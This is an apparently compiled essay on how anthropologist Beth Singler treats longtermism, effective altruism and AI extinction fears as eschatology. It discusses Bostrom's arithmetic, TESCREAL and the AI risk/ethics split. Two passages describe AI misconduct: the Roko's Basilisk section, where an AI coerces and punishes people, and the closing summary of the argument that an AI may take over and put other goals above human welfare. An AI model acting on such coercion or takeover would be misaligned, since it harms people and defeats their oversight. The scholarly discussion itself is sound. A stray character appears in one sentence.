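# Beth Singler on longtermism and effective altruism as secular eschatology

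## Longtermism, eschatology and how Singler studies belief

Beth Singler, an anthropologist of religion and artificial intelligence (AI), treats talk of human extinction by AI as eschatology, or teaching about last things and salvation. She has placed effective altruism and longtermism within that way of thinking, but does not appear to have published a full study of either movement. Her curriculum vitae, which runs to May 2026, lists no book, article or chapter with either name in its title. Her most direct comment on the two is a passage in a short essay for Campbell and Cheong's *Thinking Tools on AI, Religion & Culture* (2023).

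Singler has been Assistant Professor in Digital Religion(s) at the University of Zurich since October 2022. She trained in the study of new religious movements, which newspapers tend to call cults. At Cambridge she wrote about modern pagan witchcraft and then about the online "pro-ana" movement around anorexia. Her doctorate there, finished in 2016, was on the Indigo Children, a New Age idea that describes certain children and adults in both evolutionary and spiritual terms. That year she turned to AI at the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion in Cambridge, where she did fieldwork among AI technologists. She has since worked in Britain, the United States, Japan and online communities.

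Singler is frank that her fieldwork is small. In Singler and Cotter's interview *Artificial Intelligence and Religion* (2020), she recalled scientists who object that she has spoken to "like five people". She answered that she looks for moments when the entanglement of religion and AI is clear. Work of this kind can show that a way of talking exists and how it operates in a particular setting, but not how many effective altruists talk that way.

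### Effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find where money and work do the most good. Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, traces it to the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Crary is a severe critic of the movement, but she notes that its first concerns were poverty in the global South and the treatment of animals in factory farms. Many effective altruists still work on global health or animal welfare and are not longtermists. For example, someone who pays for mosquito nets because trials show that they save lives cheaply is practising effective altruism, and doesn't need any view about the far future to do so.

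Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Crary calls it an outgrowth of EA. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* defines EA as a community and longtermism as a belief, and people can belong to the community without holding the belief, or hold it without any contact with the community. Longtermism also comes in degrees. The理 weaker version treats the far future as one of the things that matter most, which leaves room for other priorities. Much of the criticism is aimed at the stronger version, which holds that the far future outweighs everything else.

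The two overlap most often on existential risk. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, describes existential risks as those that threaten the entire future of humanity. The term covers extinction and any permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as a worldwide tyranny that never ends. In *The case for reducing existential risks*, 80,000 Hours argues without any mathematics that such risks should come first, because a civilisation must survive to solve its other problems.

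### Bostrom's arithmetic

The version with mathematics is the one that made longtermism famous, and much of the religious comparison depends on the size of the future it holds out. Bostrom starts from estimates that he calls conservative, because they leave out both space settlement and minds that run on computers. On those estimates an existential catastrophe would cost more than 10¹⁶ human lives, or ten thousand trillion. (A billion people alive at any one time, for a billion years, at a century each, comes to that number.) He then considers a reduction in the risk of one millionth of one percentage point. If the chance of catastrophe were 20 percent, a cut of this size would bring it to 19.999999 percent. Written as a fraction the cut is 10⁻⁸, one part in a hundred million, and the expected gain is:

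10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

That is 100 million lives, a hundred times as many as a philanthropist would save by rescuing a million people. On this reasoning, if she could either rescue the million for certain or fund that very small increase in everyone's safety, she should fund the increase in safety.

The multiplication is correct, so any objection must be to its assumptions. One is that a tiny chance of an enormous gain is worth its average payoff. The philanthropist's money has only a one in a hundred million chance of changing anything, and someone who thinks it reckless to give up a million certain rescues at those odds will reject that assumption.

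The calculation also gives people who do not yet exist, and may never exist, the same weight as people who do. Some philosophers deny that anyone loses out when a happy person is never born. If only the roughly eight billion people now alive count, the same cut in risk is worth about 80 lives, far less than the million lives. But people who aren't longtermists still have reason enough to work on preventing extinction, since a cut of one full percentage point would be worth 80 million of the lives of people alive today.

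The length of the future matters just as much. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad uses Bostrom's passage to open a series of posts on how people have inflated the value of reducing such risks. A rough calculation shows how much the result can depend on a single input. Suppose that humanity faces a 20 percent risk of extinction in every century, forever, and that a billion people live in each century. If humanity survives the present century, it can expect to last about five centuries in all, counting this one, which makes five billion lives instead of ten thousand trillion. Bostrom's tiny cut, applied to this century's risk, now saves about 50 people. Reaching his figure requires assuming that the risk soon falls close to zero and stays there. This is awkward for anyone who argues both that the risk is high and that the stakes are astronomical, because a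 high risk makes the work feel urgent but, unless it falls, also reduces the number of future lives the work can be expected to save.

On a practical level, the argument also assumes that somebody can judge that a given grant or career lowers the risk by even one part in a hundred million, and does not raise it. The kind of trial that supports the use of mosquito nets could not measure that.

### What would make this an eschatology

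Eschatology is teaching about the end of the world or of history, and about who gets saved. Traditions differ, but some parts recur: a coming end, often after a time of trial; a judgement that separates people; a saved or perfected future; and a duty for believers in the meantime, such as to repent, keep watch or convert others. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), an essay from the Social Science Research Council, illustrates most of these parts with scripture. The arrival of Gog and Magog is the crisis, messianic redemption follows, and in the perfected world the wolf lives with the lamb. The essay compares fears of superintelligent AI with that crisis.

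Apocalypticism is a narrower term, meaning the expectation that the present order will end soon, often to be replaced by a perfected one. A longtermist need not be apocalyptic, because Bostrom's calculation works just as well for someone who expects a quiet million years. The urgency comes from a further belief that this century is unusually dangerous.

Calling longtermism a "secular eschatology" would mean claiming that it has these parts without a god. Existential catastrophe is the end, the 10¹⁶ lives are the saved future, and the duty is to give money or choose a career accordingly. Judgement is harder to find, since nothing in Bostrom's argument sorts the righteous from the damned. Longtermists also aim to prevent the end, whereas Christians who await the Last Day don't try to make it less likely, and no providence guarantees a good outcome if longtermists fail.

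How much these mismatches matter depends on what people mean by calling longtermism a secular eschatology. They may mean only that it resembles religious eschatology. They may mean that secular thinkers took the pattern from Christianity, perhaps without noticing. Or they may mean that longtermism does for its believers what a religion does, which is closer to Émile Torres's description of it as a "secular religion".

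Singler's general remarks about AI mostly support the historical claim. She told Cotter that even aggressively atheist people fill in their picture of AI with templates from their culture, mainly Abrahamic ones, and so fall into "very eschatological language". In Farsight's *Deus in Machina*, an interview for a futures magazine, she says that futurism draws largely on a western European and Protestant form of religion. She names Christian evangelical eschatology as one of the narratives it merges with transhumanism, the project of improving human beings through technology, and calls the process "epistemic osmosis". The idea is plausible for people who grew up with those stories, but it is difficult to test, because anyone who thinks hard about the end of humanity may arrive at a similar story without them. Singler raised a similar possibility in the conversation with Cotter, asking whether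 something in people always returns to the same big questions and similar answers, and said that she did not know.

The phrase "secular eschatology" does not seem to be Singler's own. In the 2023 essay she writes of "AI eschatological concerns". The closest phrase in her curriculum vitae is "technological eschatology", from a 2019 guest lecture on AI. A 2017 conference paper uses "Esotericism and Eschatology" in its title to describe the "X-Risk Ecosystem", the network of people and institutes concerned with existential risk. She was therefore using the word "eschatology" for these circles well before she named longtermism in print.

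### Implicit religion and methodological agnosticism

Singler usually studies secular groups through the concept of implicit religion, Edward Bailey's term for commitments that work like religion in self-described secular settings. A fieldworker needs the concept to notice religion among people who would reject that label, but not among groups that adopt it. Singler mentioned two such groups to Cotter, the Turing Church and the Church of Assimilation, whose members say openly that they are working out a spirituality in relation to technology.

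Her first case was Roko's Basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment about a future AI that punishes those who knew it might exist and did not help create it. It came from LessWrong, a web forum devoted to improving human reasoning. The Last Word on Nothing's *Redux* quotes her calling the story "an example of implicit religion" and noting that it appeared in an explicitly secular community. In her 2018 article on the case, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, she applies the term more broadly to the expectation that a superintelligent AI will be a being with agency. Singler and Eiviler (2025), in *Insights from Current Research on the Entanglements of AI and Religion*, explain that she was drawn to such discussions because writers derided "religionists" as irrational and, in the same posts, worked through thought experiments that repeated old religious debates in structure and imagery.

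If any strong commitment counts as implicit religion, then football fandom and vegetarianism qualify, and calling longtermism an implicit religion tells us little about it in particular. The label is more useful when a scholar can identify a specific form borrowed from religion, such as an argument with the same steps as a theological one, than when she can point only to fervour.

Singler uses the label without claiming that anyone is wrong. She practises methodological agnosticism, studying a belief without judging whether it is true. Singler and Eiviler take the idea from the sociologist Eileen Barker. In *Don't read this post*, Singler (2016) announced the Basilisk paper and wrote that it "will not debate the logic, or validity" of the thought experiment. She would look at how forum members drew a line between the religious and the secular, and at what the resemblance to theology showed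 about that line. She has taken the same attitude to AI itself, telling Cotter that she was "very agnostic" about whether the attempt to create non-human intelligence would succeed.

Singler used this method in 2024 at Greenbelt, a Christian festival in Britain. When an audience member asked whether AI would lead to the creation of fake religions, she asked what the person was presupposing with the word "fake" rather than answering yes or no. She took the same approach to the reverse case of Anthony Levandowski, the engineer whose Way of the Future church held that an AI able to do everything a god does is in effect a god. She told Farsight that a believer would find the notion ridiculous and that an anthropologist might reply that people have always made gods, but she declined to choose between the two views.

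An anthropologist taking this approach to longtermism could describe the 10¹⁶ future lives as a promised land without judging whether Bostrom's number is right, which depends on probabilities, population ethics and the length of the future. The comparison is an insult only if one already thinks that religion is irrational, and Singler and Eiviler reject the view that religion is an irrational residue of the past. Longtermists who take "religion-like" to mean "false" are themselves assuming that religion is irrational, and so are many of their critics.

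One of those critics uses the resemblance in a way that methodological agnosticism does not allow. In *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay posted on a forum for effective altruists, the writer compares evangelical Christians, climate scientists and AI researchers, and worries that implicit religious narratives have led Toby Ord to overstate the danger of AI relative to climate change. The argument isn't absurd, because if people would expect an apocalypse whatever the evidence, their expectation is poor evidence that one is coming. But it needs proof that the religious narrative is driving the estimate, and a similar story is not enough to prove that. Climate scientists also warn of a catastrophe that results from human conduct and requires people to change how they live, and their forecasts are judged by the measurements.

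Singler suspends judgement about whether a belief is true, but she still examines its consequences. She and Eiviler pair methodological agnosticism with what they call a hermeneutic of suspicion, which means asking what effects a story has and who benefits from it. They hope this combination will defuse "incendiary" accounts of AI that obscure immediate ethical concerns. In *Identities, AI, Religion and Hope*, Singler also objects to AI's environmental harm, its reliance on labour from poorer countries, and language models built on the work of authors whom nobody consulted. Readers who share these objections to present harms will be more likely to see talk of the far future as a distraction, but that is a judgement about priorities, and agnosticism about the end of the world cannot settle it.

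## Hope, despair and judgement in her studies of AI groups, 2016 to 2022

Before Singler took up the subject, Robert Geraci's article *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) had compared the forecasts of roboticists and futurists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both, Geraci found a world divided into good and bad, people who feel out of place in it, and hope for a perfected world where they will have new bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the new body is a machine that carries on a human mind. Geraci worked largely from popular books, whereas Singler went to a web forum and a conference. Singler's listed talks for 2016 include "LessWrong = Less Religious?", in Oxford, and a comparison of existential hope and distress in two kinds of AI group, in Belfast. The paper on eschatology in the "X-Risk Ecosystem" followed in June 2017. She also wrote *fAIth*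 (2017), an Aeon essay for general readers on the religious language of secular AI enthusiasts.

### Roko's Basilisk

In the thought experiment she presented in Canterbury in May 2016, people succeed in building a superintelligent AI that wants what is best for humanity. People it could have saved die in every year of delay, so the AI would prefer to have arrived sooner. It can't change the past, but if people living before it is built expect it to punish everyone who knew about it and did not help, some of them will help out of fear. In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko argued that such an AI might therefore commit itself to punishing those who did not help. In most tellings, it does this by tormenting simulated copies of them after their death.

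Roko had in mind potential donors who knew about existential risks and gave less than all of their disposable income to reducing them. Because a threat works only on someone who has heard it, reading the argument would be enough to put a person in danger. The argument is therefore named after the basilisk, a mythical creature that kills with a glance.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, reacted within about four hours. He deleted the post and banned the topic, writing that it had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". Singler notes that the ban lasted more than five years. Roko had mentioned one person at Yudkowsky's research institute who had nightmares about the idea.

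Singler's title, *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*, refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that someone unsure about God should live as a believer because a believer who turns out to be wrong loses little. *Who’s Afraid of Roko’s Basilisk?*, from The Last Word on Nothing, compares Roko's argument with a version of the wager that includes hell. In that version, an unbeliever who turns out to be wrong suffers forever, so belief is a kind of insurance. In Roko's argument, people protect themselves in much the same way, but with work or money instead of belief.

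Her other parallel, which forum members had already drawn, is with divine punishment. AI and Faith's *Review and Response for Religion and Artificial Intelligence by Dr. Beth Singler* repeats an example from her 2024 book, a LessWrong commenter who had met the same idea in Sunday school, where God punishes those who hear His Word and don't believe it. The Sunday school story is closer to Roko's Basilisk than Pascal's wager is, because in both stories hearing the message can leave a person worse off. But the Sunday school God punishes people because they are to blame for refusing what they heard, whereas people who haven't heard of the Basilisk are safe because there is no use in threatening them. In her interview with Farsight, Singler offers the Basilisk as an example of the "eternal tormentor model of AI". She says that people in these circles use whatever analogies seem to suit the enormous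 power they are imagining.

Singler calls this implicit religion because people who opposed religion and "Goddists", as the abstract of *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* puts it, had come up with an all-powerful judge.

In her March 2016 summary of the paper, Singler reported that some members had dismissed the post as an attempt to encourage effective altruism, here meaning donations to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit with direct links to LessWrong. The abstract of the published article mentions neither the movement nor the donations.

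### The view from LessWrong

The fundraising story is probably wrong. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a LessWrong post responding to accounts in the magazine Slate and on the website RationalWiki, points out that Roko was arguing against an AI that Yudkowsky had proposed, which would pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and reasoned better. Roko thought such an AI might resort to blackmail, and concluded that nobody should build it. When another user remarked that threats of torture were more likely to bring a mob to the institute's gates than to bring in money, Roko replied that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks". He wanted a different design that could not threaten the people who were trying to reduce existential risk.

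Most users rejected the argument at once. Their main objection was that an AI that already exists gains nothing by punishing people for what they did before it existed, since the punishment uses resources and changes nothing. Yudkowsky later said he was shocked that someone would publish an idea its own inventor thought would get readers tortured, and that he had never believed Roko was right. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* puts much of the blame for the legend on his ban, which for years kept members from explaining what they thought. It also suggests that outsiders may be tempted to "round off weird ideas to the nearest religious trope". Its writer is defending the forum, but the post quotes Roko himself on his purpose. The later *Roko’s basilisk may work on humans* argues that the usual reasons for dismissing the threat are inconclusive, but acknowledges that LessWrong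 appears to have reached a consensus against it.

This seriously weakens the comparison with Pascal. Pascal argues that the possibility of an immense reward or punishment is a reason to comply, while Roko takes a similar possibility as a reason to prevent the punisher from ever existing. Roko's argument is closer to the objection that a God who keeps a hell does not deserve worship, which is also a religious argument.

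It also rules out treating the Basilisk as something the LessWrong community believed. In a 2019 article, Singler still wrote of people on the forum working to create the being that threatened them, and she compared donations made out of fear to the indulgences that medieval Christians bought from pardoners. That comparison holds only if someone donated out of fear of the Basilisk, but according to the LessWrong post, the sites that call it a fundraising device never cite a case of anyone using it that way.

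Her claim about boundaries is much easier to defend, because it doesn't require anyone to have believed the argument. Members of a forum that defined itself against religion noticed that one member's argument resembled the idea of hell, and some of them used the likeness to dismiss him. An anthropologist can learn from their reaction how they decide what counts as rational. Singler would probably add that a story can do harm even if people don't believe it. In the interview with Cotter, she recalled people who wrote "Jedi" on the British census as a joke and so helped to make Jediism look legitimate. The Basilisk may have spread in a similar way, though most of the people who repeated it were outsiders.

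### A conference and a forum

In her 2019 article in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, Singler discusses the Basilisk alongside a much more cheerful gathering. In March 2016, while Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo was beating the Go champion Lee Sedol, a philosophical society founded by undergraduates held a two-day conference at an old British university. Singler does not name the society or the place. About 50 to 60 people attended, most of them young white men studying philosophy, science or engineering, and on the first day she counted four men for every woman.

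The speaker she calls E told the audience that there was an ethical duty to phase out suffering in all sentient beings, and that technology would let people be born with a happier disposition. When the audience brought up *Brave New World*, in which a drug keeps the lower classes content, E answered that Huxley's society was stagnant, whereas happier people would be more active and go out and explore. The discussion moved on to posthumans, beings so altered that we might not recognise them as human, and to a future among the stars in which the Earth was disposable. E also told the young academics in the room to do more than write journal articles.

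In a session for newcomers, Singler remarked that the society's search for one rule to ground all of ethics sounded rather like religious talk of God as the basis of morality. The members strongly denied it. Neither her impression nor their denial settles the matter, since many nonreligious philosophers have also looked for a foundation for ethics.

Her other group was the forum LessWrong, which she mostly read without taking part. In its 2016 survey, 84 percent of those who answered the question on religion held no religious views, but only about 30 percent came from families without any, so most members probably grew up around some religion. This fits her idea that secular futurists absorb religious stories from their surroundings, but many secular people in Britain and America who never think about AI also grew up around religion.

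Singler uses the conference as her example of existential hope, in which humans outgrow their limits and live well, and LessWrong as her example of existential despair, in which machines dominate them. She argues that both begin in anxiety about the present, and that apocalypse in its older sense includes both ruin and rescue, often for a minority whom the speakers themselves define. She relies on Geraci's summary of the early Christian hope, in which God overthrows the oppressors, makes a perfect world and raises the righteous in glorified bodies. In the hope expressed at the conference, posthumans have the glorified bodies, and the merging of nanotechnology, biotechnology and computing replaces God's intervention in history.

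Little at the conference matches the part about a minority. E wanted relief for every sentient being, believers or not. Most of the audience were young white men, and it is fair to worry that they were the ones planning the future, but this does not show that they meant to exclude anyone. The Basilisk does divide people into those who helped and those who knew but did not help. Yet it does so in a future that has gone well, since Roko's punisher is an AI built to benefit humanity. LessWrong therefore had its own utopia, and the contrast between a hopeful group and a despairing one is too simple.

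Two cases cannot show how common such stories are. The conference is anonymous, so nobody can check what E said there, and the evidence of despair on LessWrong comes mainly from one episode, six years before Singler's fieldwork began. Singler and Cotter discuss a larger collection, the 181 tweets Singler had gathered containing the phrase "blessed by the algorithm", but three of these referred to things she had said herself. By 2022, as Singler records, she was also publishing on the Terminator films and on novels about the singularity, the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence. Those chapters are relevant to where the stories come from, but not to who believes them.

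### The pledge as a tithe

The same 2019 article contains Singler's fullest early comment on effective altruism. She writes that forum members had remarked on the movement's overlap with LessWrong, and that anyone who expects a superintelligence to be the best source of human flourishing will find it logical to give charitable money towards creating one. She also discusses the pledge run by Giving What We Can, an organisation within the movement. Signatories promise at least ten percent of their income, for life or until retirement, to whichever organisations can use it best. The pledge is not legally binding, but the movement talks openly of helpful peer pressure, and members can choose to have their giving checked each year. Singler calls this a form of secular tithing that begins with a spoken ritual. She also quotes the movement's advice on winning over friends, which includes giving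 them copies of a book by the philosopher Peter Singer.

This describes the practice well. A churchgoer would recognise the ten percent, the public promise and the effort to persuade others. But a tithe is not an eschatology, and the pledge contains no mention of AI or the end of the world. Most effective altruists who give to AI causes are mainly trying to prevent a disaster, not to hasten the arrival of a superintelligence, and some would prefer that nobody built one.

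### What carries over to longtermism

Longtermism got its name only around 2017, after the conference and long after the Basilisk, so none of this early fieldwork was about longtermists as such. Her account of prophecy applies to them most easily. She argues that a prophetic warning is both a criticism of how people live now and a call to action, so scholars should study the actions it leads to as well as the story. Bostrom's calculation is such a call, because it implies that a philanthropist should turn down a million certain rescues.

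Pascal's wager also fits Bostrom, and fits him better than Roko, because Bostrom too sets a tiny chance against enormous stakes and concludes that you should act. But Pascal's reward is infinite, so his argument works whether the chance of God is one in ten or one in a billion. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives are a finite number, so evidence that the chance is too small can defeat a longtermist's argument in a way it can't defeat Pascal's. If the philanthropist's money cuts the risk by one part in ten billion instead of one part in a hundred million, the expected gain falls from 100 million lives to one million, and her two options come out equal.

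Singler told The Last Word on Nothing that utilitarianism's emphasis on numbers "can elide the messier aspects of human experience". Her remark could apply to this kind of sum, but it was the journalist who then mentioned effective altruism. Judgement, which Bostrom's argument lacks, is the theme that applies least well to longtermism, because the one clear judgement scene in Singler's early work comes from a post that its own forum removed.

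To go further, a researcher would have to spend time with longtermists and ask whether they expect the crisis in their own lifetimes, and how they talk about people who know of the danger and do nothing. A survey covering both family religion and estimates of the chance of catastrophe could test the idea that longtermists inherited their expectations from Christianity. If people from secular homes gave much the same estimates as people from devout ones, a religious upbringing would be a poor explanation for their fear.

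## The 2023 essay that names effective altruism and longtermism

### FTX and the extinction statement

Effective altruism was already in trouble when Singler named it alongside longtermism. Its best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a third-year student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he met William MacAskill. As Táíwò and Stein recount in *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, MacAskill pitched him on "earning to give", making as much money as possible in order to donate it. Bankman-Fried went to work for the trading firm Jane Street and later founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. A court has since sent him to prison for fraud.

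People then argued about whether Bankman-Fried's ideals had anything to do with his crimes. According to a Lawfare review of his book *Stealing the Future*, the journalist David Morris allows for greed and negligence but mainly blames a belief, picked up from effective altruism, that the ends justify the means. The theologian Maaike Harmsen makes a similar charge in Christianity Today's *What Silicon Valley’s New Ethical Thinking Gets Right—and Wrong* (2024). She also cites a Time report that leaders of the movement, including MacAskill, had ignored repeated warnings about Bankman-Fried.

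Ozy Brennan, a writer from the LessWrong community, defends the movement in Asterisk by arguing that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud and that every large movement includes some people who do evil things. That's true, but it doesn't address the complaint about the warnings.

The worry about ends justifying means is greater if the end is paradise, and Torres has asked what would then be "off the table". Singler does not appear to have commented on FTX or Bankman-Fried, and neither name appears in any title on Singler's CV.

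Singler's essay is about a one-sentence statement on AI. In it, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, declared on 30 May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatures. The signatories named in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as many academics and a former president of Estonia.

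Singler found the statement "so full of apocalyptic portents". Her reply, "How I Stopped Worrying and Learned to Question the Apocalyptic AI", is a two-page essay in a collection by women scholars. Its editors, Campbell and Cheong, thought that alarmed white men were dominating the debate, and asked each contributor for 500 to 1,000 words. Readers shouldn't expect footnotes at that length, but one piece of her evidence is wrong. She presents three newspaper headlines as responses to the statement, but the first, from the Daily Star, is dated 19 April 2023, almost six weeks before the statement came out. She may have been thinking of an open letter from March that called for a pause in large AI experiments. The error doesn't weaken her comparison with religion, but it makes the statement look like the cause of a panic that had already begun.

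### The TESCREAL label

The essay names effective altruism and longtermism only once, in a bracketed list that spells out the acronym TESCREAL. The acronym, from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism and cosmism are nearly the same thing, a hope of settling space and creating or becoming minds very unlike ours. Singularitarians expect machines to overtake human intelligence. Rationalism here means the LessWrong community rather than the philosophical tradition.

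Gebru and Torres group the seven movements together because of their history. As Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they start with the eugenicists who followed Francis Galton and wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and by the 1990s genetic engineering had made it possible to imagine improving people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres argue that the other movements grew out of transhumanism, share many of its members and keep the old prejudices about race and intelligence.

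They also find a shared eschatology, in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do any intellectual task people can, will solve all our problems if it has the right values and will probably destroy us if it doesn't. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they add that developers use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

Torres (2023) introduced the term in June in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. The paper making this case did not come out until 2024, so Singler took up the label before its inventors had published their full argument. Gleiberman (2023) had already connected effective altruism with transhumanism that April, describing the movement in *Effective Altruism* as a "Trojan horse" for transhumanist aims.

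Brennan objects that the label groups together people who disagree about what matters most. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to build a superhuman AI that won't kill everyone, so research should stop. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, thinks that people who delay AI are to blame for the deaths of sick children. In Asterisk, Brennan grants that the two men share some unusual premises, including that AI will determine the course of the future, just as Republicans and Democrats would seem to a medieval peasant to have much in common. Brennan complains that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven views as holding all of them, although many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

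Interviewed for Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, Brennan saw less common ground between the two sides. Andreessen expects AI to change the world roughly as much as the internet did, whereas many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or make everyone immortal. Brennan still acknowledged some overlap, remarking that Lutherans most hate a different kind of Lutheran.

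Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that TESCREAL is "highly polemical" and leaves out strands in the history of AI that don't fit the story. He said there had been little serious academic discussion of it because Gebru and Torres use social media to attack anyone who disagrees with them. Torres replied that the idea is relatively new and increasingly popular, and that whether it is polemical depends on who is judging. Torres added that people have good reason to be upset about a movement so powerful and so often racist.

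This may excuse the tone, but it leaves Lazar's historical point unanswered. People who went into AI to translate Russian or read X-rays don't obviously belong in a history that runs from eugenics to paradise. The TESCREAL label is much better for tracing who influenced whom than for describing what a particular person believes. For example, an effective altruist who buys mosquito nets falls under the label but need not have an eschatology.

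It is also an odd label for Singler to borrow, because scholars of new religious movements have long been wary of relying too heavily on former members' accounts of a group. Torres is a former transhumanist and self-described "ardent apostate" who considers the movement dangerous. Torres may still be right, since people who leave a group often know it very well. But a methodological agnostic would normally compare such an account with what current members say, and Singler doesn't do that in this essay.

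### The schism between risk and ethics

Singler then adds her own suggestion, which is to look at these people sociologically. She sees a "growing schism" between people in AI Risk, who worry about extinction, and people in AI Ethics, who worry about biased algorithms, misinformation, unreliable chatbots and lost jobs. She places many TESCREAL voices on the risk side. The conflict reminds her of faiths in which some believers work "in the here and now" while others look ahead to a tribulation, a rapture or the arrival of a god. She also thinks the two camps have begun to copy the verbal violence of religious feuds.

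There is real hostility between the AI ethics and AI safety camps. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson comparing them to Monty Python's People's Front of Judea and Judean People's Front. Häggström is a mathematician whose own sympathies are with safety, which Singler calls AI Risk. He had expected each side to tell the other to be quiet, but he found that such demands came overwhelmingly from the ethics side, apart from an occasional snide remark by Yudkowsky. The explanation may be innocent, since people who already get the headlines have little reason to ask anyone else to stop talking.

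The ethicists complain that talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms. Häggström points out that it could also draw attention to them by making people more interested in AI's effects in general, and he describes two early studies that tentatively support this. One tracked several measures of attention to AI ethics after the open letters of spring 2023 and found that attention rose substantially over the rest of the year. In the other, an experiment, people became more supportive of work on AI ethics after reading about AI safety concerns. Neither study is conclusive. GPT-4 came out the same spring as the letters, and its release alone could have made people more interested in every kind of AI problem.

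Singler's side has a stronger case about money than about attention, because attention may grow but a donor's budget is limited. By Bostrom's arithmetic, a minute cut in the risk of extinction outweighs almost any present harm. In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres argues that this reasoning would favour a tiny cut in existential risk over saving billions of living people. Torres also admits that in 2021 no TESCREALists were calling for anyone to be sacrificed. According to Asterisk, large effective altruist funders such as Open Philanthropy support charities for present people as well as future ones. This is somewhat reassuring about what donors do in practice, but it doesn't show that the arithmetic is harmless, because these funders don't follow it to its conclusion.

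Where to give also depends on how strong the evidence for the danger is. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about the threat from AI would make spending on poverty, global health or climate change relatively more attractive. Calling the threat religious isn't a reason to doubt it. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price replies to critics who say that claims of existential risk "sound closer to a religion than research", and argues that governments have to deal with present and future risks together.

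The introduction to the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, the *Statement on AI Risk*, similarly mentions a "broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI", and the press release calls it crucial to address the harms people already suffer. An ethicist could fairly answer that such sentences are easy to write. Still, they make it hard to describe the signatories as believers who have given up on the present world.

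The schism also fits longtermism less well than it seems to. Singler contrasts a "shorter-term view" with a coming age, but Häggström wants to drop the language of near-term and long-term. In 2020 the most respected forecast was that transformative AI would arrive in about three decades, but by 2024 many estimates were under ten years. Someone who expects AI to kill her children within a decade is worried about people alive now and needs no theory about future generations. Häggström still accepts the longtermist argument, but for this reason he no longer likes to use it in public.

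A fear like hers is more apocalyptic than Bostrom's calculation and less longtermist, because it doesn't depend on the far future. If this is a schism like those in a church, it lies within effective altruism, which has members on both sides. Brennan describes people who support both, working to prevent engineered pandemics and giving a fifth of their salaries to buy malaria nets.

### The Millerites and their harvest

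Singler calls existential risk a more recent version of older apocalyptic accounts, "and therefore subject to some of the same flaws". Her example is the Millerites, followers of the American preacher William Miller, who expected Jesus to return in the 1840s and finally settled on 22 October 1844. She writes that they turned away from farming and harvesting. The flaw she means is treating nature as something God has given to human beings, which they can take for granted once the end is near.

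The comparison is flawed because the Millerites were waiting for an event they welcomed and could not have stopped. People who expect Jesus to return in October have no reason to harvest their potatoes. Longtermists want to prevent the catastrophe they foresee, so they have more reason than most people to keep up practical work.

Someone who is convinced that the end is near may well stop saving for a pension or lose interest in slower problems, even while trying to prevent it. A small piece of evidence on the other side appears in Asterisk, where Brennan knows of people who keep working on vaccines while worrying that everything will be pointless when the world ends.

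Climate change is a better test of Singler's point about nature. Toby Ord puts the chance that it will cause human extinction at one in a thousand, and Brennan argues that a longtermist who takes that figure seriously should consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists don't campaign for a ban because they think other threats are larger. This is a judgement about probabilities, and it could be mistaken even if it doesn't come from a belief in dominion over the Earth. Singler's criticism applies better to the hope of settling space, because people who expect to leave the planet may care less about its condition.

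Expecting the end of the world doesn't make people careless in every tradition. Harmsen writes in Christianity Today that when Jesus returns, he will judge people partly by how they have treated the Earth, which gives believers a reason to farm well.

The Millerites' prediction had the advantage that everyone could see on 23 October that it was wrong. A century without extinction would not disprove a forecast that gave it a 10 percent chance. Critics are right to find this unsatisfying. Like Singler, Just Tech compares fear of AI with earlier doomsdays, in its case by listing predicted dates for the apocalypse. Such a list should make us suspicious of anyone who names a date, but it provides little evidence about extinction. Every prediction of human extinction on it must have failed, since otherwise nobody would be here to read it.

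### A "god-to-come" and the people who would control it

Singler's last claim, about power, is that the existential risk account is a story in which AI is a "god-to-come" that only certain voices can placate and control. Earlier in the essay, she describes the danger as coming from "fully sentient" AGI. Sentience matters to the comparison with a god because a machine that feels nothing could not be angered or moved by pleading.

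Sentience isn't part of the usual argument for AI risk, which Häggström sets out as follows. Evolution produced the human brain by crude trial and error, and it would be strange if the result were the best possible thinker. People can therefore probably build machines far better than themselves at the kinds of thinking needed to take over the world, and may do so fairly soon. Unless the builders get such a machine's goals right, it may put other goals ahead of human welfare.

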